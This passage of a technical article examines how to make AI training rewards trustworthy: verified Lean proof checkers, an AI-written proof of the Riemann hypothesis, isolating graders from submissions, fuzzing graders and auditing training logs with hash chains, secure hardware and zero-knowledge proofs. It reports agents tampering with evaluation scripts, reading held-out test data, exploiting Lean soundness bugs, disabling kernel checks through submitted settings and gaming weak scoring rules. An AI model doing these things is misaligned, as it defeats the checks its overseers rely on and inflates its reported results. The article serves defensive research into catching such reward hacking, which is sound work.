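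Stored proofs have an advantage for a grader that is missing from Paulson's argument. They let Comparator move a proof out of the process that ran untrusted code. In Milner's design, the kernel and the user's code share a process, and most proof assistants, unlike Candle, have no proof that this is safe.

Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO built a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates Lean's data types into simpler constructions and checks the result. The tool also rejected the two exploits that nanoda had caught. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) lists a public collection of 36 checkers and a revision of Lean's logic that makes checkers easier to write.

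### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner considered verified checkers the real solution. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the two that Lean has shipped with since October. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and its proof in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all the definitions and theorems as true facts about sets. False has no such interpretation, so if the set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm never accepts a proof of False.

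The proof didn't make the checker slow. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Con-leche still runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the memory bug had already shown that a runtime can undermine a kernel. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. A refinement proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues for running both on the grounds that any remaining errors are most likely in the compilers and runtimes, and Lean and Rust are unlikely to have the same one. This is a better use of diversity than comparing two unverified kernels, because the proofs have already ruled out the mistakes that two programmers might make when implementing the same rules.

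Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which makes the argument partly circular. A soundness bug in that kernel could in theory have led it to accept a false theorem about con-leche. Exporting the proof and checking it with nanoda can reduce this risk. Candle's theorem also covers the machine code, while the guarantees for con-leche and con-ron cover only the source code.

A single command now runs a proof through the official kernel and the four additional ones: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, so corruption is more likely to cause a crash than a wrong verdict.

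### A proof of 17 million lines

These tools had a demanding test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no accompanying paper, so nobody could review it by reading it.

Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, had set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The occasion was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. In many cases, nobody had yet asked the questions systematically. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers answered all four within about a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports:

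- Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the official statement.
- Is the proof valid? The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers in other programming languages accepted it.

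*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda checked the full export in just under 28 minutes, while Schiller's compilation of the archive took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The machines differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but most of the time went into running the code that builds the proof rather than checking the result. This suggests that leaving out the second or third kernel would save a training pipeline little time.

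One critic, Nielsen, argued that the proof established nothing because it relied on a geometric condition that its author had defined as always true. Schiller confirmed that the condition occurs in the proof but showed why Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a certificate for a number n might have two parts, one trivially true and the other stating that n = 2 + 3. Anyone who builds this certificate for 5 can use the second part to prove that 5 = 2 + 3, and the trivial part doesn't affect that proof. Schiller also searched all the files for words associated with kernel bypasses, read every match and found no theorem that had bypassed the kernel.

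A proof checker therefore doesn't have to judge whether the intermediate steps make sense to a mathematician. This keeps the checker small, but also means a strange-looking proof isn't evidence of cheating.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether AI would soon produce a false proof that fools experts for a while. The "yes" side wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but turns out to be flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

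The bettor who expects this to happen has a background in formal methods and security. AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving because the reward is easy to compute, and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. The bettor also points out that OpenAI hasn't made clear whether it found all its Lean bugs by looking for them or discovered some as reward hacks during training.

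The other bettor writes metaprograms for Lean and also expects more soundness bugs, some of which AI models will exploit. The bettors disagree about how long a false proof would withstand inspection. Any such proof must pass through the inert export file, so experts can load it into a clean copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code. Exploits tend to break when examined this way. For example, when someone writes the faulty data type from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the code reaches the kernel. Everyone who reviewed that file could find the trick.

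The Riemann proof is correct, so it doesn't settle the bet, but it shows how much expert attention a famous result gets. A training run has no comparable protection, because it may produce millions of proofs of theorems that interest nobody, and it rewards each one long before 48 hours have passed. A grader could therefore accept many false proofs even if the sceptical bettor wins.

### False statements as a test of the grader

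It is unclear how often models exploit Lean during training. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He considered the apparent exceptions publicity stunts. But training can reward a model for an exploit it didn't intend. The grader would have rewarded DeepSeek-Prover-V2 whether or not the model treated the unfinished step as legitimate. Rute, who hadn't seen the model's reasoning, suggested that it may have done so.

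In May 2025, GasStationManager proposed detecting such cases by placing canaries, which are statements known to be false, in the training data. If the grader accepts a proof of a canary, the grader is faulty. A variant includes both a statement and its negation and raises an alarm if the model "proves" both, which works even when nobody knows which one is true.

A canary gives no false alarms as long as its statement really is false, and it tests the entire path from the front end to the recorded reward. But it can miss rare exploits. If a model exploits a bug in one of every 1,000 attempts at a false statement, 1,000 canary attempts have a 37% chance of missing it, and 5,000 have about a 0.7% chance. Training on canaries would reinforce the exploits they expose, so the trainer has to leave them out of the weight updates.

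GasStationManager also warned that if developers discard every version of a model that a canary catches, the remaining models may have "evolved" to avoid canaries and still exploit the bug elsewhere. GasStationManager didn't know whether this would happen in practice. Rute said that a language model may not even try to prove an obviously false statement. Canaries would need to look like plausible open questions, and their writers would have to be sure that they are false.

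GasStationManager's other idea was to have a second language model read each accepted proof without access to Lean. In a small trial, o3 and Claude Opus 4 both noticed the unfinished step in the DeepSeek proof. They also rejected a valid proof by the same DeepSeek model because they couldn't follow its compressed steps. Another participant, Thomas Zhu, pointed out that o3 had reported nonexistent errors in the unfinished proof, while Opus 4 had missed real ones. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. But a reader with this error rate could only be used to select proofs for closer inspection. If its verdict changed the reward, the model being trained would be penalized for correct proofs that are hard to read.

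## How small can the code that computes a reward become?

A proof checker can be small because the rules of its logic determine which proofs are valid. Most rewards come from other kinds of grader, which differ in how much people must trust. The table compares four. All four also depend on the processor, the operating-system kernel and the code that carries the score to the trainer.

| Reward | What decides the score | What else must be right | Size of the deciding code | What a proof could establish |
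|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | Code that extracts the answer and compares it | The answer key, and any algebra library that recognises equivalent forms | A few lines for identical text, far more with an algebra library | The grader accepts an answer only if it equals the key |
| Machine-checked proof | A proof kernel | The formal statement, the permitted axioms, the export tools and the runtime | About 5,000 lines for Lean's official kernel, 4,000 for HOL4's | Accepted theorems follow from the axioms |
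| Hidden unit tests | The tests and the test runner | The compiler or interpreter, the secrecy of the tests and the isolation of the submission | Depends on the task | The recorded score is the one the tests gave |
| Reward model or model judge | The model's weights and its prompt | The model's training data, the inference engine and the graphics-processor software | A line count would leave out the weights | The intended model ran, and its verdict reached the trainer |

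A grader can compare answers or check an exported proof without running anything the model wrote. Unit tests have to run the model's code, so the trusted computing base must also include whatever isolates that code from the tests and the score. Using a mainstream operating system for this isolation adds tens of millions of lines of trusted code, while using the seL4 microkernel adds about 10,000.

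Proofs can also serve as rewards for ordinary programming. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, with Dafny's verifier in the grader. Each of the 618 training prompts gave a formal specification and an empty function to fill in. The researchers later had to distinguish successful verification from changes to the specification, because satisfying a weakened specification does not complete the task. Such a grader therefore needs a comparison step like Comparator's. Its trusted code is also larger than a proof kernel because Dafny relies on an automatic prover. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls work on training directly against program verifiers "newer and thinner" than other work on checkable rewards.

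### Comparing answers

Comparing two pieces of text takes a few lines of code, but a correct answer can be written in many forms. A plain comparison would reject 1/2 when the answer key has 0.5, and GRPO could then make the model less likely to give a correct answer. Developers therefore often use SymPy, an open-source computer algebra library, to convert both answers into mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal. This adds a parser and a large library to the trusted code.

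Reflection AI trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, partly on mathematics questions, and based its grader on an open library called math-verify. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the original code rejected correct answers in notation it did not support, such as a square root typed as plain text. It also accepted some wrong answers because it converted them into the wrong kind of SymPy object. The developers added the missing notation and converted numeric and symbolic answers separately.

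They also changed the questions to suit the grader. They kept only mathematics questions with a numeric or symbolic answer and dropped those whose stored answer SymPy could not read. They rewrote questions that left the form of the answer open, adding the units, the precision and any physical constants. The comparison is much simpler when a question asks for a speed in metres per second to one decimal place than when it just asks for the speed. The rewriting happens once, before training, and people can inspect the result, whereas the comparison code runs on every answer. The developers had to leave out proofs, explanations and questions with several answers, which narrowed the range of tasks.

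### Why a model judge has no specification

A refinement proof needs an abstract description of what the program may do. For a grader that uses an answer key, that description is easy to write: accept an answer if and only if it equals the key. Nobody has a comparable description that gives the right helpfulness score for every possible answer. Developers instead train a reward model until its scores fit examples of human preferences. If someone could write a formal rule for helpfulness, they could run it as the grader and would not need the model.

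A proof could still show that the inference software computes exactly the function that the weights define, but not whether that function gives high scores to bad answers. Developers can only measure the judge's accuracy on the answers they test. Reflection AI found that judges were inconsistent even on simple physics questions. When the stored answer was 3.5 m/s, a judge might or might not accept 3.51 m/s, or the same speed in centimetres per second. Its developers removed questions for which the judge graded the same answer differently on different occasions.

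The code around a judge is ordinary software, which developers can isolate and check. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a model judge with several such protections. The grading rubric enters the container only after the agent's turn ends. The system takes the grade from the judge program's output instead of from a file the agent could change, and it compares the program's fingerprint with that of the released version. It also ignores instruction files that the agent leaves in the workspace, and marks test output as context so that text imitating the grading prompt has no effect. These measures protect how material reaches the judge and how the grade is returned, but they cannot stop a submission from misleading the judge through the text the judge has to assess, as happened in Froger and colleagues' training runs.

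Developers can also leave less for the judge to decide. For web search questions, Reflection AI's grader first gives a 1 to any answer that matches the stored one after normalisation. It then gives a 0 to any answer longer than both 150 characters and 4.5 times the length of the stored answer, because long answers often hedge between alternatives. The judge grades only the remaining answers. For coding tasks, a judge looks for reward hacking in submissions that have passed the tests. It can only reduce their reward to 0, so its mistakes can penalise honest work but can't make a failed submission succeed.

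### Keeping the submission out of the trusted code

When a grader runs submitted code, people have to trust everything that code can change. Zeng and colleagues reduce how much must be trusted by rebuilding each program from source, which discards any compiled file the agent prepared, and by running it as an unprivileged user. Their own attacks showed that rebuilding was not enough. In one Java task, a component in the submission replaced the test runner and reported that every test had passed. The grader now loads its own test runner first. In another task, the build unpacked a copy of the official version of the program the agent was supposed to write, so the grader now scans every file the agent can write, including the contents of compressed files.

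Their grader also gives a 0 if the build fails, fewer tests run than expected or time runs out, so a submission cannot pass by preventing the tests from running. This rule is safe for a benchmark, but in training it can penalize a correct answer because a machine broke. It would be better to discard such attempts. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports checking all 14,601 task environments before training and removing the faulty ones, so that their failures would not be scored as zeros.

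That project puts the checker in the sandbox after the agent has finished, runs it once and then deletes it. The agent never sees the tests, but it may have altered the environment in which the checker runs. Reflection AI also used a shared environment for its terminal tasks at first, but found that this was generally not robust to reward hacking and moved the grader to a separate environment. For its software engineering tasks, it copies only the submitted patch into a separate environment, so the agent's other changes to its machine don't reach the grader. For some of these tasks, the grader also rejects patches that change which tests run or how the test program loads its code.

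Despite these measures, Reflection AI kept looking for failures during training. It used other judges to examine groups of attempts for suspicious successes and for different grades on nearly identical patches. These checks mattered because Beam's training produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. A grader that wrongly rewarded one in a million would have reinforced about 100 false positives.

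*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a stricter separation in a system whose agents search for better solutions to research problems. The agents' weights do not change, but the search keeps whatever scores well. The scoring programs, hidden data and credentials are never mounted in the file system the agents can see. Agents may propose changes to their own prompts and tools, but a protected core rejects any proposal that changes even one byte of a grading file.

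Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not systematically search the logs for one. The agents still gamed weak scoring rules four times, usually within a single round. For example, one rule rewarded neural networks for having few parameters but did not count constants written into the program. Counting those constants fixed the rule. Ganesan considers the scoring programs the main remaining risk, since two of them stayed exploitable for a full round.

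The most instructive error involved no gaming at all. Ganesan pointed one agent to a table of record sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The agent chose the entry for 31 inputs, where the aim was to use as few comparisons as possible, and wrote the scoring rule. The record was 180. For a network with n comparisons, the intended and the installed scores were:

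intended score = (186 − n) / 11

installed score = (n − 175) / 11

The installed rule gave 1.0 to an ordinary network with 186 comparisons and 0.455 to the record. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, so the search would have ranked it below the current one. The system's safeguards included test cases with known outcomes, an audit by an agent that tried to cheat, and a recheck by an agent that never saw the scoring program. All of them missed the error because they tested whether the program accepted valid networks, not whether better networks scored higher. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no harm. Isolation could not have prevented it, but a one-line specification for networks with n and m comparisons could have exposed it: if n < m, then score(n) > score(m).

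### Locking one part at a time

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of individual protections in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image classification and sentiment analysis. Each workspace contained the script that scored the model and the held-out test data. A scripted attacker tried to change the scoring script and to use the test data during training, under four sets of rules called trust regimes.

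| Trust regime | Score comes from | Test data during training | Tampering succeeded | Data leak succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open workspace | The script in the workspace | Readable | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluation locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | Readable | 0% | 100% |
| Test data locked | The script in the workspace | Blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

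Neither lock affected the other route. The percentages come from 120 runs per regime for each of two language models, and both models gave the same results. Because the attacks were scripted, the repetitions show only that the locks reliably stop these particular attacks. Atinafu and Cohen exclude escapes through the operating system and note that their monitoring can miss files read by a separate program that the agent starts.

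They also ran two kinds of agent instructed only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs and never touched the test data. This count includes any patch to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose, and pools equal numbers of runs from the two kinds of agent, so one kind may account for most of the attempts. The language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen chat model, were small and are now old. Locking the evaluation stopped all the tampering but lengthened the median run by roughly 25% to 31%. With an agent that changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%.

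*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate based on 419 exploits, some of them deliberately elicited, from three public agent benchmarks. For each exploit, it identifies which of six isolation measures would have made the route impossible. Running the grader in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure. It would have closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks in each of four categories: access to hidden data, control of the grader's files, undeclared files that reached the grader, and scores read from an untrusted place. Running the agent as an unprivileged user would have closed about half of the routes to hidden data and to the grader's files. Blocking network access and restricting system calls would each have closed only 2%. These figures may overstate the benefit, because an agent that finds one route closed may look for another.

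None of the six measures helped when a grader treated a failure as a pass, or when its tests accepted something they should have rejected. Isolation can also fail when the submission contains settings for the grader. In one Lean task, a separate grader rebuilt the whole project from scratch, but the submitted source contained a setting that turned off the proof kernel's check. The false proof received full marks. The remedy is to take all the checker's settings from outside the submission.

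### Testing a grader before training

Developers can find many of these errors without a formal proof by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many awkward inputs and looking for failures. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to graders for mathematics answers, code and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). For each kind of task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty grader and a stricter one and gave both the same answers. An answer that the faulty grader accepted and the stricter one rejected was probably a false positive.

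The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are. The effect of each successive repair is more useful. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the rest. For code, ignoring printed text and checking the values that functions return cut the false positives from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest.

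Ray then let simple search programs choose among prepared answer templates, guided only by the reward. With the faulty mathematics grader, one search reached an average reward of 0.97, although the strict grader accepted only 15% of its answers. In a separate test, random trials always found an exploit within four attempts. A language model has a far larger space to search, but it also gets far more attempts.

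The same method works on existing software. When Ray tested math-verify, it accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on what the task's author required. A stricter grader based on SymPy rejected all 60 wrong answers and accepted all 40 correct ones. However, it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might wrongly reject some correct answers in a more varied test. Ray also warns that the strict graders are only reference programs and that nobody has proved them correct.

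In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) releases a task only if it passes a similar test, in which the grader must give a 1 to every honest solution and a 0 to every scripted cheat. Three released tasks have 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats between them. Most of the cheats complete the task correctly but add one forbidden action, so only that action can cause a 0. Whenever someone finds a new flaw, it becomes another scripted cheat. For example, one grader searched the submitted files for a leaked secret but missed a disguised copy, and the search now covers that form too. The honest solutions guard against scoring correct work 0, a mistake that did occur in trial runs.

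Ghosh's grader also calculates the reward from a signed record of the episode, so anyone with the record can repeat the calculation. Repeating it does not correct a bad reward rule, however. Ghosh lists one known way to pass a task with code that treats a test case specially, and warns that a model trained against these graders may find flaws that ordinary runs do not reveal.

Language models now write some graders, so developers need even simpler checks on those graders. In an early version of *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of computer-use tasks, the model that wrote the graders could see how another model had set up each task. Some of its graders set a success flag without checking anything, or gave credit if a file existed, even an empty one. An automatic scan now rejects such patterns before a task enters the collection, but a scan like this finds only the mistakes its developers thought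 to list.

### Verified training code

A correct reward can still have the wrong effect if the training software miscalculates the update. The best-known attempt to verify that calculation is Certigrad, which Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill presented in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Selsam later reported three of the soundness bugs in Lean. Certigrad trains models whose calculations include random steps, so it can only estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Its developers wrote it in Lean and proved that these estimates are unbiased:

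E[ĝ(θ)] = ∇ E[L(θ)]

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, ĝ is the estimate the program calculates, and E is the average over the random steps. A single estimate may be far off, but the average is exactly right. A wrong sign or a missing term in the code would make the proof fail. Certigrad trained a small image-generating network about as well as TensorFlow, a standard library.

The proof treats numbers as exact, but the running program uses rounded numbers and an unverified numerical library. The theorem would also need a different form for GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group and clips large changes, so its update is not in general an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward. Someone would first have to define a correct GRPO update. *CertRL* (Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) covers reinforcement learning more directly. It proves in Coq that two textbook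 algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to the right result. It verifies the mathematics of those algorithms, not the software that trains language models.

No published training system appears to have a grader that is formally verified from end to end. BenchShield comes closest, with a formal model of the whole path from submission to score, but it was built for benchmarks. It describes the path in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps, with phases for setup, the agent's work, handover, grading, score collection and release of the results. A program called TLC searched this finite model for forbidden states, such as one in which the agent controls a file that belongs to the grader, and confirmed that an honest run can reach the end.

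That result applies only to the model, because no refinement proof connects the model to the software that runs. BenchShield instead records what happens in each run and checks the record against the model's rules. In 60 test runs with deliberate exploits, it never certified the result as clean, though it reached no verdict in eight of them. But this checking adds 34,000 lines of Python to the underlying evaluation software, more than three times the length of seL4. Not all of those lines are trusted, but the trusted code also includes the operating system and the container software.

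For proof tasks, the verified part could be much larger. Candle's file-based checker already has a proof that covers its machine code. To turn it into a verified grader, someone would still have to prove that it checks the intended statement, that no other program can interfere with it, and that the trainer receives its verdict unchanged.

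## How can logs and checkpoints be checked without trusting the system that wrote them?

Even if a small, verified grader gives the right score, large unverified programs log that score and use it to compute a new checkpoint. Developers can make those programs produce evidence that a much smaller program can check afterwards.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The methods below assume that nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

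In a hash chain, each hash covers the new log entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose entry 500 records a reward of 0 for a calendar function, and someone later changes it to 1. This changes h_500 and every hash after it. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy.

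Recomputing a long chain to check one entry is slow, and a Merkle tree avoids this. The logging program hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. A log of 2^20 entries (about one million) takes 20 rounds. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each round. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The auditor combines them with the entry's hash in order and compares the result with the root. For a billion entries, 30 hashes (960 bytes) are enough.

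Both methods fail if the same program controls the log and the only copy of the final hash, because it could change the log and recompute the hash to match. A copy of the hash therefore has to reach another machine or organisation soon after the program writes each entry.

A match shows that nobody has changed the entry since the root left the machine, but not that the entry was true when the program wrote it. If a trainer records a 0 for a missing reward, as in Verma's example, the tree preserves the wrong 0. The tree also has no record of attempts that the program never logged.

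### Public logs and signed models

A public append-only log lets outsiders keep copies of its roots. Whenever the operator publishes a new root, a short proof shows that the new log begins with the entire old one, so the operator cannot quietly remove or edit entries. The best-established example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari require evidence that a public certificate is in such logs. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive.

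Model signing lets people detect changes to a finished checkpoint. The publisher hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a standard tool for this in April 2025. The tool can also use Sigstore, a service that links each signature to an identity and records it in a public log.

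A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show what training produced them. Developers can sign models today, but there appears to be no public log of the individual rewards or training steps from a large reinforcement learning run.

### Repeating the training

An auditor can check whether logs and checkpoints are accurate by repeating the computation with the same data, settings and random seed. The main obstacle is rounding. Different types of graphics processor divide a large calculation in different ways, so they add numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently. Over many training steps, these differences grow until the repeated run's weights are clearly different from the original's.

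*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to check training despite hardware differences. In its scenario, a client pays a company to train a model and suspects the company of adding harmful data or cutting the training short. Both the company and an independent auditor calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the hardware-related differences between their results.

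Rounding fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a boundary. For example, to two decimal places, 0.12499 rounds to 0.12 but 0.12501 rounds to 0.13. The company therefore records which way it rounded values that might cause this problem, and the auditor follows the record when the two would otherwise disagree. In the experiments, the auditor had to correct about 20 to 25 values per training step, fewer than one in ten million of those recorded.

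The company and the auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the weights are identical at every checkpoint. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down and follow the first branch where the hashes differ. With about one million checkpoints, it takes 20 such steps to find the first checkpoint that doesn't match. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A company that refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

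The method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA processor for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding records took up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50.

A dishonest company could choose its borderline roundings to favour one model over another, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that it could choose only among models trained with the agreed data and settings. The amount of computation is a more serious limit, since the auditor has to repeat the entire run. They also leave distributed training across many machines to future work.

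*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes three later methods for checking inference, the running of a finished model. The first, Verde, fixes the order of additions so that several types of NVIDIA processor give identical results. The second, the draft's own, reproduced the exact output of a 4-billion-parameter model by imitating the order in which the original processor had added the numbers. The third, DiFR, accepts small differences and tests statistically whether the claimed model produced the output.

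### Checking samples inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read or change. They can also provide attestation, a signed statement about which software is running there. In principle, a company could run all of its training this way. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Trusting What You Cannot See* with ViT-Large, an image model, and the time rose about 31-fold, from 6.8 to 210.7 seconds. The larger models they tested didn't fit into the protected memory.

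The AFTUNE system trains models on ordinary graphics processors and uses secure hardware only for checks. It divides the run into blocks, for example four layers of the model over eight training steps. During training, the company hashes the data that enters and leaves each block and sends the hashes to the client. The client later picks some blocks, and a secure processor reruns only those. Attestation assures the client that the right checking program ran, and the weights remain secret.

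The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, has 14 billion parameters. Recording the evidence slowed its training by 14% to 32%, depending on the size of the blocks, and each check took 25 to 84 seconds. The evidence took up 165 to 315 GB for every 2,048 training examples, but the company can delete it after the audit.

Sampling works better when someone has altered more of the run. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong, checking ten at random finds at least one of them about 65% of the time, but if only one block is wrong, ten checks find it 1% of the time.

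The secure processor also rounds differently from the graphics processors, so AFTUNE must accept small numerical differences. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide changes within this tolerance. For training, successful attacks on the weights needed changes far larger than the ordinary differences. For inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some attacks needed changes only as small as those differences, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision. They exclude attacks on the secure hardware itself.

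### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. A company could use one to show that a checkpoint came from the agreed training procedure while keeping the weights and data secret. The auditor would have to trust the mathematics behind the proof and the program that verifies it, but not the company's computers.

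Existing systems for proving training steps are slow. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reviewed them in June 2026 in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They found that the most advanced example for training, VeriLoRA, proves a single step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, and that step changes only a small set of added weights. For training all the weights of a 10-million-parameter image model, Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes per step. Existing systems also prove an exact-arithmetic version of the calculation, which differs slightly from what the graphics processors computed.

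Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for much larger runs:

- Before training, the company publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
- At every step, it hashes six sets of intermediate results per layer and adds them to a public hash chain.
- Separate devices hash the traffic between the company's machines, which makes it harder to invent records of a run that never took place.
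- An auditor picks steps and individual numbers at random. The company repeats those steps and proves that the chosen numbers are correct, including the rounding.

If the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers, the probability of missing a change to 1% of all the numbers is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. But if someone had changed only one number in 100,000, a sample of that size would miss the change about 95% of the time.

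The proposal's estimate is that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier estimate that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000-fold. The new estimate is lower mostly because the proposal involves proving only samples. Proving one training step would still occupy 1,024 graphics processors for about seven hours, according to the proposal's figures.

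Nobody has built this system. It requires a proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how to change the weights) in the number formats that graphics processors use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no such proof for a full language model and say they would have to redesign the protocol if this part failed. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data. Extending it would require the company to commit also to the random seeds used to generate the model's answers and to the rule that computes the reward. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where that rule is a fixed program. A small, deterministic grader would therefore make this kind of proof easier too.

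| Method | Largest model | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay with rounding records (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus a complete second run by the auditor | Measured |
| All training inside secure hardware (Jin and colleagues) | ViT-Large | About 3,000% more time | Measured |
| Sampled checks inside secure hardware (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 14–32% more training time, plus the checks | Measured |
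| Zero-knowledge proof of one step (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion parameters, few of them trained | About 250 seconds per step | Measured |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | None yet; designed for 405 billion parameters | 2–10% more for training, plus the proofs | Estimated |

### Proof systems that accepted false claims

The program that verifies a zero-knowledge proof can have bugs, just as a proof kernel can. *Unfaithful Claims*, a March 2026 report by the security company OtterSec, describes flaws in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each system could accept a proof of a false claim, even a mathematically impossible one.

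A verifier tests a proof with challenges that the prover must not be able to plan for. To avoid a live exchange, these systems derive the challenges from a hash, which has to cover every value that the challenges are meant to test. All six systems were flawed because the hash left out some of those values. Including them took one or two lines of code. Four teams released the fix within about a week of the report, and the last fix came on 5 March 2026.

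OtterSec partly blames the way researchers publish these methods. The published security proofs usually describe a live exchange, in which this mistake cannot happen, and programmers have to work out the hashing themselves. Ordinary tests also missed the flaws because they use honest provers. As with seL4 and CompCert, the errors were in a part that the proofs did not cover.

Formally verifying the software is one response, but the verification has to cover the right layer. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, used Lean to verify part of S-two, a proof system made by StarkWare. S-two translates the run of a program into a large set of equations. The team proved that if those equations have a solution, the program could have run from the stated start to the stated end. While working on the proof, they found a missing check in an early version, and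 StarkWare fixed it before using S-two in production.

This proof would not have ruled out the flaws that OtterSec found. It assumes that the random values in the equations are suitable, and it doesn't model all of the surrounding code. Nexus, one of the six affected systems, is built on S-two's prover.

Later work comes closer. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) covers the derivation of the challenges and connects its security theorem to an executable verifier. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for checking language-model inference, has a Lean formalisation of its verifier down to the byte level, but its unproved parts include a central cryptographic assumption and the way rounding errors spread.

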